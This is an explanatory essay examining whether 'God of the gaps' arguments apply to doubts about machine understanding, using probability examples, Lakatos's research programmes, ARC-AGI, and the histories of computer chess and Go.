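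*In What Sense are God of the Gaps Arguments Fallacious or Legitimate?* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the argument. The first is that God is at work somewhere in nature because nobody has proved otherwise, which amounts to a claim about who has the burden of proof. The second is that an event has no natural cause because nobody has proved that it has one. According to the article, neither version is fallacious once its hidden premises are stated, and the second is considerably stronger, provided that strong evidence supports those premises.

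This defence also helps sceptics about machines. It is not a fallacy to argue that a model doesn't understand division because it keeps getting division wrong. The strength of the argument depends on premise 2, that is, on how reliably the task would reveal the ability. Kojonen (2016), in *The God of the Gaps, Natural Theology, and Intelligent Design*, points out that failing to see bacteria in the bathroom is no reason to think there are none. Similarly, a badly designed test could fail to reveal an ability that a language model has.

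We can put numbers on the word "probably" in premise 2. Suppose 100 systems have some ability and 100 lack it, so that any one of them has a 50% chance of having it. On a fair test, 20 of the systems with the ability fail, and so do 90 of those without it. A system that fails therefore has an 18% chance of having the ability (20 out of 110). Now suppose the test is unfair because of an auxiliary factor, which is a cause of failure separate from the ability, such as an unclear instruction. If 70 of the systems with the ability now fail, along with the same 90 without it, a failing system has a 44% chance of having the ability (70 out of 160). That is close to the original 50%, so failing the unfair test is almost no evidence that a system lacks the ability.

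Two people can also agree about what happened in a test and still disagree about the system if they began with different levels of confidence. On the fair test, someone who was 90% confident of the ability beforehand should still be 67% confident after a failure, while someone who began at 10% should drop to about 2%.

How a critic found a failure matters as much as what the failure was. If an able system makes a mistake on 2% of prompts, a critic who tries 100 prompts and publishes any mistakes has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of finding at least one. A system without the ability would almost certainly make one. If we start out thinking the system is equally likely to have or lack the ability, learning that the critic found a mistake lowers the chance that it has the ability only to about 46%. The number of mistakes out of all the prompts tried would be far more informative. This weakens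 the evidence from Marcus's proposed bet that he and Davis could find many failures in a day, unless they also reported how often the system succeeded. Davis made a similar complaint about Alexander's selective retest.

A sceptic who argues from "this system does not" to "no such system ever will" also needs the premise that people have looked long enough to have found a way if there were one. Turing doubted premises of this kind. In reply to people who thought human behaviour followed no complete set of laws, he described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict new ones. If people could not discover the rules of such a small program by watching it, their failure to find laws of human behaviour was weak evidence that no such laws existed.

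A failed search can be thorough enough to count as evidence, though. Kojonen reports a thought experiment by the philosopher Del Ratzsch, in which scientists spend ten thousand years trying to explain the natural origin of life and the difficulties keep growing. Ratzsch thinks they would then have learned something about what natural processes cannot do. Kojonen adds that physicists already rule out perpetual motion machines based on what they know about nature. A claim that language models will never do something could in principle be supported in either way. But the search so far has lasted only a few years, and the difficulties have mostly been shrinking.

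### The argument from the record

The God of the gaps objection can be written out as follows, with two extra steps that some of its users add:

1. Sceptics have pointed to many tasks that machines could not do.
2. Machines later did those tasks.
3. The tasks that machines cannot do now are similar in the relevant ways.
4. Therefore, machines will probably do the present tasks too.
5. A machine that does these tasks understands.
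6. Therefore, machines will probably understand.

Someone who accepts the argument only up to step 4 can fairly ask the sceptic for a reason that will last longer, but any conclusion about understanding also requires premise 5.

Defenders of machine understanding often conflate three conclusions that need different evidence. The first is that the present system already has the ability. Alexander had some evidence for this when he reworded the question about the keys left in a pub and the same model got it right. The second is that later systems will gain the ability, which is the most that a newer model's success with the four cookies could suggest. If it took a new model to count the cookies, Marcus may well have been right about the old one, and he would be wrong only if he had meant that no system of that type could do it. The third is that a system that performs the task understands,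 and neither of Alexander's retests bears on that without a view about what understanding is.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives an example of how extra testing can do little to settle a dispute when people disagree about what a result would mean. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in an early frontier model. Critics and supporters largely agreed about what the model did, but disagreed about whether it counted. A survey some two decades earlier had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

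As far as step 4, the argument is an induction, and Laplace, who closed Newton's gap, also left a rule for inductions of this kind. If something has happened s times in n trials, and nobody knew anything about its frequency beforehand, his rule of succession puts the chance that it happens next time at

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

If nine gaps out of nine have closed, the chance that the next one will close is (9 + 1)/(9 + 2), or about 91%. The added 1 and 2 come from treating every frequency between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start, which has the same effect as having already seen one gap close and one stay open.

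The rule is less encouraging about several gaps at once. After nine closures, the chance that the next ten gaps all close is

10/11 × 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 19/20 = 10/20,

because each denominator cancels the numerator after it. So a record that makes it very likely that any particular gap will close leaves only an even chance that ten more will all close. The rule also gives no dates. A sceptic whose doubt rests on ten different tasks should expect to lose most of them, but not necessarily all, and not necessarily soon.

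The figure of nine out of nine is suspect, because people remember the gaps whose closing made the news. If a fuller search turned up six more tasks from the same period that machines still could not do, the record would be nine out of fifteen, and the rule would give 10/17, or 59%. That estimate may be a little low, since gaps that are still open may yet close. People can also forget gaps that have closed. Few now list indexing among the things machines have learned to do, but *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) recalls experiments at Cranfield in the 1960s in which automatic indexing, based purely on the words in each document, outperformed expert indexers. The researchers wrote that the results seemed to "offend against every canon on which we were trained as librarians".

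A fair count would use a list that someone made before the results were known. Turing's list of disabilities comes close. Machines now use words properly, make mistakes, and have found mathematical proofs that are really new. Nobody has shown that a machine enjoys strawberries and cream or falls in love. Most of the remaining items were never tasks, so there is no agreed way to test whether a machine has achieved them.

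A commenter on *Larmer on God of the Gaps reasoning* describes the trouble with gaps arguments as a "pessimistic induction". Philosophers use this name for the argument that present theories will probably turn out to be false, because so many accepted theories have. The AI version would be that the next prediction that a machine will never do something deserves little trust, because so many such predictions have been wrong. This is a good argument against confident predictions of this kind, but it doesn't apply to a critic who only reports that this year's model fails some task.

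Premise 3, that the remaining gaps resemble the closed ones, is harder to defend than premise 2. Kojonen argues that science's past success gives strong grounds for expecting it to solve problems closely resembling those it has already solved, but much weaker grounds for expecting it to solve very different ones. He places arguments for God along a continuum according to how closely the phenomenon resembles things science has explained. People will disagree about where each argument belongs, so he thinks "God of the gaps" should be the conclusion someone reaches after weighing an argument, not a label for dismissing it.

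The same ordering is possible for tasks. A new mathematics problem closely resembles old ones, and developers can train a model on many such problems because a computer can check the answers. Bringing up a child, or running a school well for ten years, gives far fewer attempts to learn from and no set of correct answers to check against. The remaining tasks are also likely to be harder for machines than the average task on the old list, because every attempt at them so far has failed. Turing's warning about the English children applies to optimists too, because seventy-odd years of progress is also a small sample. Knowing why earlier gaps closed is a better guide than counting them. If a particular gap closed because developers could score millions of attempts automatically, for example, we can ask whether they could do the same for the next one.

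The number of closed gaps, however large, does not support premise 5. Kojonen separates gaps in science from what he calls limit questions, such as why there is something rather than nothing, which science may raise but cannot answer by its own methods. Progress in closing gaps is no reason to expect progress on limit questions. Searle's and Feser's doubts raise limit questions, because no task would settle them. Someone who holds that understanding consists of abilities like those on Hills's list can accept premise 5, but because of that account of understanding, not because of the record of closed gaps.

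### The sceptic's dilemma

Sceptics who cite an AI system's failures as evidence that it lacks understanding must also count its successes as evidence against that view. Failures support their doubt only if a lack of understanding makes failure more likely, in which case it also makes success less likely.

Any test that could support a doubt about a system's ability must also be able to weaken that doubt. Before a test, the probability that a system has an ability is the average of what it would be after a failure and after a pass, weighted by how likely each result is. Of the 200 systems that took the fair test, the 110 that fail each have an 18% chance of having the ability, and the 90 that pass each have an 89% chance. The weighted average is 50%, where the example began. If one result lowers the probability, the other must raise it.

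The two effects need not be the same size, however, as the following invented tests show. Each starts from even odds.

| Test | Able systems that fail | Other systems that fail | Chance of ability after a failure | Chance of ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 20% | 90% | 18% | 89% |
| Unclear instructions | 70% | 90% | 44% | 75% |
| Very easy | 1% | 20% | 5% | 55% |
| Leaked answers | 20% | 30% | 40% | 53% |

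Failing a very easy question almost rules out the ability being tested, while passing one is only weak evidence for it. Critics tend to pick very easy questions, such as counting cookies, so it isn't necessarily unfair for them to give a failure a lot of weight and a later model's correct answer very little. But they can't keep dismissing passes as they accumulate. Ten passes on very easy questions would raise the probability that a model has the ability from 50% to 89%, provided that the questions were independent of one another. If all ten were about cookies on plates, they would be little better evidence than a single pass.

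Sceptics can also discount a pass by arguing that the system had seen the answers. That is reasonable if they have evidence of a leak, such as the questions turning up in the training data, but not if their only evidence is that the system passed.

Critics who keep coming up with new tests also have a good defence. To say that a system has general intelligence is to claim that its abilities are broad. No list of successes can fully establish that claim, because nobody has a full list of what human intelligence includes, but one important missing ability counts heavily against it. Looking for missing abilities is therefore the obvious way to check. The new failures don't have to follow a pattern, as long as the abilities matter. Bridewell and Isaac, in *Computational Modeling and Consciousness*, give these critics credit for progress in AI, because they tell developers what to work on next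 when they identify intelligent behaviour that a model lacks.

Bridewell and Isaac also write that each historic success in AI has shown "our definition of intelligence is inadequate". The successes alone don't show this. If people believe that doing X is enough for intelligence, and a machine does X, they can either conclude that the machine is intelligent or give up the belief. To give up the belief, they need a separate reason to think that the machine is not intelligent. People had such a reason with the early programs, which played chess or proved theorems by mechanical search on computers that were "otherwise inept". That reason is much weaker for a model that converses, writes software and proves theorems.

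Searle and Feser can accept the other side of the dilemma, at the price of giving up blunders as evidence, including the funny ones.

### The mirror charge

Believers in machine understanding can make the same mistake as people who put God in the gaps. They see a model do something remarkable, cannot imagine how anything could do it without understanding, and conclude that it understands. "Understanding" fills a gap in the explanation, as divine action did in Newton's account of the solar system. Religious writers have a similar reply to their own critics. Kojonen mentions the phrase "naturalism of the gaps" for the assumption that every mystery will turn out to have a natural solution, whether or not experience sufficiently supports it.

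ELIZA's users show how this can happen. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot, opened his 1966 paper *ELIZA* with the saying that "to explain is to explain away", which he thought fitted AI programs especially well. Once someone explains a program's workings in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and observers think they could have written it themselves. The users who thought ELIZA understood them were filling a gap in their knowledge of how a short program worked. The gap is far larger with language models, because even the engineers who build them cannot fully explain how the models arrive at their answers.

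Weizenbaum's saying can't be true of everything, though. A full account of how the heart pumps blood doesn't show that the heart isn't really pumping. Turing compared the study of the mind to peeling an onion. We explain some operation of the mind mechanically, decide that it was only a skin over the real mind, and strip it off to find another skin. We may eventually reach the real mind, or we may come to a last skin with nothing in it. In that case the whole mind is mechanical, and finding a mechanism inside a computer would be no reason to deny that the computer understands.

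The mirror charge therefore applies only to people who have no evidence except their own bafflement. Chen and his colleagues say that general intelligence is the best explanation of the models' varied successes. This is better than bafflement if the explanation predicts something further, which might be that a model will cope with unfamiliar problems that call for the same principles. If "general intelligence" is only another name for the successes, it doesn't explain them. It also matters what believers expect researchers to find inside the model. If they expect internal states that track how the parts of a subject connect and that guide the answers, an explanation of how the model works could confirm or refute their claim. They were relying on the gap if any explanation at all would make them lose interest.

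### When a change of standard is fair

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* offers two explanations for why people revise their tests of intelligence once machines pass them. People may be rigging the tests to keep a sense of superiority, or they may be learning what intelligence is. Both surely happen, so it is useful to be able to tell them apart in a given case.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos faced a similar problem with theories, since scientists and cranks both often keep a theory when the facts seem to contradict it. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, described a research programme as a "hard core" of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. He said that every programme has unexplained failures, so having them does not by itself discredit it. A progressive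 programme predicts new facts. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory and a short stretch of a comet's path to calculate that the comet would return in seventy-two years, and it did. In a degenerating programme, supporters adjust the belt only to accommodate facts they already know. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose supporters had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society, and explained only afterwards why it had come in Russia.

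*Summits and Goalposts* applies this distinction to AI. A sceptic's hard core might be that language models do not understand, with a protective belt of claims about which tasks require understanding. When a model does one of those tasks, the sceptic has to adjust the belt. A progressive sceptic explains how the model managed without understanding, works out where that method should fail, and risks being wrong by predicting a failure that nobody has yet looked for. A degenerating sceptic also changes the standard, but avoids that risk by picking a task that models are already known to fail and claiming that it was the important one all along.

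The essay's example of a fair change is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Chollet first defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, then designed puzzles to measure it. After an OpenAI model scored about 80% on the original version in late 2024, a harder version followed, and then an interactive one in March 2026 that tests exploration, planning and goal-setting. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition built around the tests, gives one reason for changing them, which is that models' scores seemed to benefit from a new form of overfitting, in which models adapt to this kind of puzzle in ways that may not carry over to others. The organizers could not tell how much this had helped. They say they will accept that AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for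 AI.

This is a fair way to move the goalposts, but it limits what each new version can show. Its designers look for tasks that models do badly, so a low initial score largely reflects how they chose the tasks. Later results are more interesting, especially how quickly models improve and whether they need special training to do it.

A change of standard is legitimate, then, when the old test has proved a poor measure of the ability and the critic sets the new one in advance. The fact that a machine passed the old test is not enough to show that the test was poor. Good evidence would be that the machine cannot do closely related things that people who pass can do, or that it had seen the answers. The critic should choose the new test's questions, its passing mark and what a pass would mean before seeing any results. Declaring the old test worthless only after a machine passes it is evasion,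 and so is leaving the new one so vague that no result could count as a pass.

The demand to specify the test in advance comes from Karl Popper, and Lakatos thought it was too strict as a rule for whole theories. He said that if someone had asked Newton's followers what would make them abandon his theory, some would have been as nonplussed as the Marxists. A sceptic can likewise be wrong about one task without having to give up the whole position. Lakatos did not even think it dishonest to stick to a degenerating research programme and try to revive it, as long as its record stayed public. For sceptics about AI, that would mean admitting that the machine passed and that they had expected it to fail.

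Sometimes a requirement that seems new is one people already held without noticing. *Summits and Goalposts* describes a graduate seminar about whether chatbots can be friends. A student with friends known only through text realized that they had all assumed they would meet if one of them travelled near another. The student noticed this when thinking about a chatbot friend, which could never meet anyone. The assumption already applied to human friends, since it would have hurt if one had come to a meeting a short drive away and never got in touch, so the student had not invented it to exclude chatbots. We can test a new requirement for understanding by asking whether people already hold one another to it. A rule that anyone who understands arithmetic never makes a mistake in a long calculation would fail this test, because no teacher applies it to pupils.

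Lakatos's distinction also applies to believers, whose protective belt consists of attributing failures to the wording, the settings or the size of the model. These excuses are often correct, but someone who thinks of one only after each failure is protecting a belief, just as a sceptic does by repeatedly finding a new essential task. Alexander's explanation of the misplaced keys would have been more convincing as a forecast. He could have written a dozen new questions with the misleading "now" and a dozen without it, then predicted which ones the model would get wrong.

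## Chess and Go before and after machines won

Chess and Go are two of the best-recorded cases of gaps that closed. For decades, experts wrote down what they thought a machine would need to beat the best human players, and sometimes when they expected it to happen. A match has a definite result, so we can check how much the experts got right.

### Chess

Simon and Newell, two founders of AI research, made the most famous forecast in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the text of a talk Simon gave in November 1957. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued. They based their confidence on a few early programs, including one of their own that found proofs in logic. They concluded that there were already "machines that think,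 that learn, and that create" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived*, 2020).

Simon and Newell expected computers to solve hard problems by using heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out the few possibilities worth considering, rather than by calculating everything. They thought people solved problems in the same way. On that view, a chess champion would be a step toward a machine that could handle any problem people can.

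The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He compared these hopes with the results so far and reported that Simon and Newell's chess program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice, and that no program could yet play even amateur chess.

Dreyfus thought chess was hard for computers because they lacked a skill that human players use. He drew on a player's spoken commentary, published by Newell and Simon, in which the player first notices an undefended rook and only then works through ways to attack it. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". He thought that players zero in by taking in the whole board at once, with most of it at the edge of their attention, and that computers could only count out. Counting out was enough for tic-tac-toe and checkers,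 but in chess the number of possible sequences grows too fast. He put Go in the same class of games as chess and thought significant progress with such games would need "computers of an entirely different sort".

AI researchers of the time described their programs as early steps on a continuum toward human intelligence. Dreyfus replied that, by this standard, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. Two years later he lost a game of chess to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

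Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, disagreed with Dreyfus about whether machines could think, but like Dreyfus he expected chess to require much more than calculation. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone. He thought any program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

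The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in a 2019 book how Hofstadter came to this view. His friend Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had told him about experiments in which expert players recognized a type of position at a glance and knew what kind of strategy it called for. Hearst argued that programs would never match the best players without a general ability to perceive patterns and recognize abstract concepts.

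In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match, mostly by calculating sequences of moves. A program of this type lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to a certain depth. It scores the final positions with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up the values of the pieces (one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop) and adjusts for features such as king safety. Then it works backward, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Suppose that move A allows replies leading to scores of +1 and −3, and move B allows replies leading to 0 and +2. The opponent would answer A with the reply leading to −3 and B with the one leading to 0, so the program plays B.

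The program can also skip many positions. Once it has found that B guarantees a score of 0, it can reject A as soon as it finds the reply worth −3, without checking A's other replies. *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), by Deep Blue designer Feng-Hsiung Hsu, shows how much this saves. Deep Blue typically looked twelve moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. With 38 choices at each turn, that makes 38^12, or about 10^19, positions. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have needed about 1,500 years to examine them all. Skipping the pointless branches cuts the number to about 4 billion, which takes twenty seconds.

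Hsu thought that Deep Blue's evaluation function probably judged a single position no better than a middling amateur would, but that the depth of its search made up for this. For example, a program with no concept of a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, will still avoid one if it searches far enough ahead to reach the positions in which it has lost a rook. Researchers found that searching one move deeper added 200 to 300 points to a program's rating, enough to win about four out of five games against the shallower version. This steady gain first made Hsu believe that a computer could beat the champion.

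Hofstadter had already changed his mind by then. In February 1996 an earlier version of Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Kasparov but lost the match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said in an interview that The Spokesman-Review printed. He now thought a machine could play well without deep thinking. At a meeting at Google in 2014, he said his old guess had been "dead wrong".

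Ernest Davis, who later tested GPT-3 with Marcus, thought that the 1996 match had both refuted and vindicated Hofstadter. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis observed that Deep Blue had no idea of strategy and could not work out whether a bishop on a black square would ever be on a white one. No part of the program worked out general facts about bishops, so the ability to talk would not have been enough for it to answer. This is good evidence that Deep Blue didn't understand chess, because anyone who does can answer the question easily.

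But Davis also thought the match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" about the power of abstraction, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to find where Deep Blue was weak. He added that this essential point would hold even if a later program overcame that advantage, as one did the following year. Kasparov's victory gives the point little support if a defeat would not have counted against it.

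Most commentators in 1997 agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent, but they disagreed about why. The computer scientist David Gelernter granted in Time's *How Hard Is Chess* that a human would need significant intelligence to beat the champion, but he wrote that Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot. McDermott (1997) argued in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that the machine was too narrow, since it could not recognize a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. By the end of the article, though, he allowed that it was "a little bit" intelligent.

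McDermott rejected the popular argument that Deep Blue had no intelligence because it searched blindly. He pointed out that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. Grandmasters may choose moves by comparing the position with 10,000 others they have studied. They call this insight because they are unaware of the comparisons, but a computer that did the same would look as laborious as Deep Blue.

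McDermott and Hofstadter both compared Deep Blue to an aircraft, which flies without flapping its wings. Hofstadter meant that a machine can play chess without thinking. McDermott meant that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that aircraft fly. The comparison can't settle the matter because flying stands for different things in the two versions. Hofstadter used it to stand for playing well, which everyone agreed Deep Blue did, while McDermott used it to stand for thinking, which was in dispute.

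John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, focused on what researchers had failed to learn from chess. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated on breeding racing fruit flies. In his view, programmers had replaced thought with computing power and neglected useful methods such as dividing a position into parts.

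McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He expected people to play almost as well as on an ordinary board, because they would consider different regions separately, but he expected programs like Deep Blue to be unable to search deeply. Changing the board in this way tests understanding, and a win on the ordinary board doesn't show how a program would handle the change.

### Go

After Deep Blue's victory, attention turned to harder games. "Chess Isn't Tough Enough" was one of the papers in AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), a collection from an AI workshop. Hsu recalled that many critics dismissed Deep Blue's methods as suited to one narrow problem and pointed to Go, where the best programs could not beat a typical novice. These critics predicted that no Go program would ever challenge the best players.

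In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. Critics who said that Go was harder for computers than chess were applying an existing standard. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good had written in *New Scientist* that Go's principles were "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess". An experienced player may call a move good because it looks influential, but be unable to give a beginner a better explanation. Good thought that programmers would have to state such judgements precisely or design a program that learned. The blog Isegoria reproduces part of his article.

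George Johnson explained why Go was harder than chess for computers in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). A chess player has about 35 legal moves on average, and a Go player about 200. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.5 million possibilities in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. A computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look fourteen moves ahead for a single move in Go. It would also have no good way to score the positions it reached, because a single stone can decide whether a large group survives.

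David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told Johnson that brute-force searching was "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and that a program would have to "play smart like a person". Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, thought computers might not beat humans for a hundred years or more. He said a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. Johnson wrote that a computer's victory over a human champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing".

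Ten years later, Hsu forecast that engineers could use brute force to build a champion-level Go machine within another ten years. He guessed that searching a trillion positions a second would be enough.

Other programmers had already found a different way to score positions. In 2006 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone won a tournament using Monte Carlo tree search. This method plays many quick, partly random games from a position to the end and counts how often each side wins. It plays more of these games from the moves that have done best so far. In 2013 Crazy Stone, given a four-stone head start, beat the Japanese professional Yoshio Ishida.

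AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, combined this kind of search with neural networks. DeepMind's researchers described the method in *Nature* in January 2016. They first trained a policy network, which suggests moves, on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players on an internet server. It learned to predict the player's actual move 57% of the time. They then made a second version by having the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusting it to make winning moves more likely.

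Next, the researchers trained a value network, which estimates who is winning. They took about 30 million positions, each from a different game that the second version had played against itself, and had the network learn to predict the winner. AlphaGo used this network in place of the formula that nobody had been able to write for Go.

When AlphaGo chooses a move, it follows one line of play after another from the current position. At each step it takes the move with the highest score on this formula:

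average result so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the probability that the first policy network, trained on human games, assigns to the move. N is how many times the search has passed through the position, n is how many times it has tried this move there, and c is a constant. When the search reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of a fast trial game, and adds that average to the record of every move that led there. After many thousands of repetitions, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

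Suppose that c is 1, results run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the search has passed through a position 10,000 times. One move has a P of 50% and an average result of 0.50 over 9,900 tries, so it scores 0.50 + 50/9,901, or about 0.505. Another has a P of only 1% and an average result of 0.48 over nine tries. It scores 0.48 + 1/10, or 0.58, so the search tries it next. If its results stay at 0.48, the bonus shrinks and the search goes back to the first move after about thirty more tries. If they improve enough, AlphaGo may end up playing a move to which its policy network gave a low probability.

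AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake to some commentators. The policy network estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000, but the search rated it as strong, and AlphaGo won the game. Lee later said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him it was creative.

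Lee won the fourth game with a brilliant move of his own, the 78th, to which the policy network had assigned a similarly low probability. AlphaGo responded with a mistake, but the value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70%. That estimate fell sharply only about eight moves later.

Fotland and Hsu had each been partly right. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its match with Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, so it did not win by brute force. But Hsu was right about the date. McCarthy had said that dividing the board into parts was "absolutely necessary for Go". Nobody programmed AlphaGo to do that, although its networks may have learned something with the same effect.

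### The premise that both sides shared

The optimists missed their dates too. Simon and Newell were thirty years early about chess and almost as early about mathematics, if we count a new theorem proved by a computer at Argonne National Laboratory in 1996, which McDermott mentions. Herbert Gelernter, who wrote a program that proved geometry theorems, claimed in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but Dreyfus found no sign of this in 1965.

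Kasparov made the opposite mistake. According to a 1990 Scientific American article by Deep Blue's designers, he was asked in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he said "No way". Ten months after he said this, their earlier machine, Deep Thought, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be chess champion within ten years | It took forty years |
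| Hofstadter, 1979: a program that can beat anyone at chess will have general intelligence | Deep Blue beat the champion and could do nothing else |
| Kasparov, 1988: no computer will beat a grandmaster before 2000 | One did so in ten months |
| McDermott, 1996: computers will need many years to challenge the best chess players | Deep Blue won the next year |
| Hut, 1997: Go may take a hundred years or longer | It took nineteen |
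| Hsu, 2007: brute force can produce a champion-level Go machine within ten years | AlphaGo did it in nine, with learned networks and much less searching |

These forecasts show that people with first-hand knowledge predicted dates that were far too early or far too late. They cannot show how accurate experts usually are, because they are only the forecasts that people remember.

The mistakes about ability are more relevant to the debate about understanding. Many sceptics and optimists assumed that a machine would need some broader human ability to play like a champion. Dreyfus thought digital computers lacked the necessary ability and inferred that they would not play well. Johnson expected that a machine able to win at Go would be approaching human intelligence. Both were wrong, because Deep Blue and AlphaGo beat champions without having general intelligence.

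The lesson of Go is slightly different, because the people who said it required judgement were partly right. AlphaGo's policy network picks out a few promising moves from the whole board without working through their consequences, which is close to what Dreyfus called zeroing in. The tree search then does the counting out. Dreyfus had even quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that tasks such as recognizing patterns might need a computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which is a fair description of a neural network. He was wrong to think that digital computers could not work in this way.

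But AlphaGo had this kind of judgement only for Go. It couldn't play chess or explain its moves, and weak players have since found ways to beat Go programs stronger than AlphaGo. People who raise the God of the gaps objection can fairly count chess and Go as gaps that closed, but neither victory supports their further inference that a machine that can do a task understands anything beyond it.

### The AI effect

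Hofstadter's reaction to Deep Blue is an example of the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The AI historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. Hofstadter popularized a saying he attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler's own version was that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. The roboticist Rodney Brooks noticed that when people find out how a system works, they call it just computation.

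The first version of Tesler's saying is about what people call AI, while his own version is about intelligence itself. Reading printed text with software was once a central problem in AI and is now ordinary engineering, but people can stop calling it AI without changing their minds about intelligence. Only Tesler's own version implies that people are moving the goalposts.

People do not always think less of a task after a machine succeeds at it. Hofstadter reacted differently to music, the subject of another of Simon and Newell's forecasts. At the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist play a little-known mazurka by Chopin and an imitation by EMI, a program by the composer David Cope. When he asked the audience which was which, many of the music faculty mistook the imitation for Chopin. Hofstadter was terrified that the qualities he most valued in people might turn out to be a "bag of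 tricks", but he did not conclude that composing needs no depth.

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether people change their standards in five experiments with 5,111 participants in all, published in 2023. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*, reports that their interest began when AlphaGo was beating top players and they noticed that people discussing the news sounded defensive and turned to what AI still could not do.

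Santoro and Monin began with a list of twenty human attributes. They thought humans share ten of these with AI, including using language, using logic and remembering things, and that the other ten are distinctive to humans, including having beliefs, feeling love, being moral and having a sense of humor. A survey of 200 people supported this division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all twenty, but the difference was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

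In the main test, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings than those who had read about trees.

One later study tested whether the effect came from thinking of any nonhuman thing in human terms, and another tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

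Santoro and Monin called their result the AI effect, but it differs from what McCorduck and Tesler described. In the experiments, people who read about AI gave more weight to the attributes machines lack when judging what matters to being human. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to give less weight to attributes that humans share with machines, such as logic, but they did not. In debates about understanding, the charge of moving the goalposts usually includes both shifts.

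These experiments also measured views about being human, not about intelligence or understanding. Someone could decide after reading about AI that love is more essential to humanity, and still think either that a machine understands chess or that it doesn't. Most of the attributes closest to understanding, such as using logic and language, were on the shared list, where ratings did not fall. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that they collected their data before ChatGPT made language models widely familiar, and they wonder whether regular users still feel threatened.

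The studies support a general suspicion that news about AI affects what people say is special about humans. They can't show that a particular sceptic was unreasonable to change standards, and Hofstadter was reasonable to change his, because Deep Blue could only play chess.

### The ELIZA effect

People also make the opposite mistake. Hofstadter described the ELIZA effect, named after Weizenbaum's chatbot, as reading far more understanding than is warranted into words that computers string together. His simplest example was a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU" at the end of a transaction. The message is fixed, but a naive customer might think the machine is grateful. Weizenbaum wrote with alarm in 1976 that very short exposures to a fairly simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

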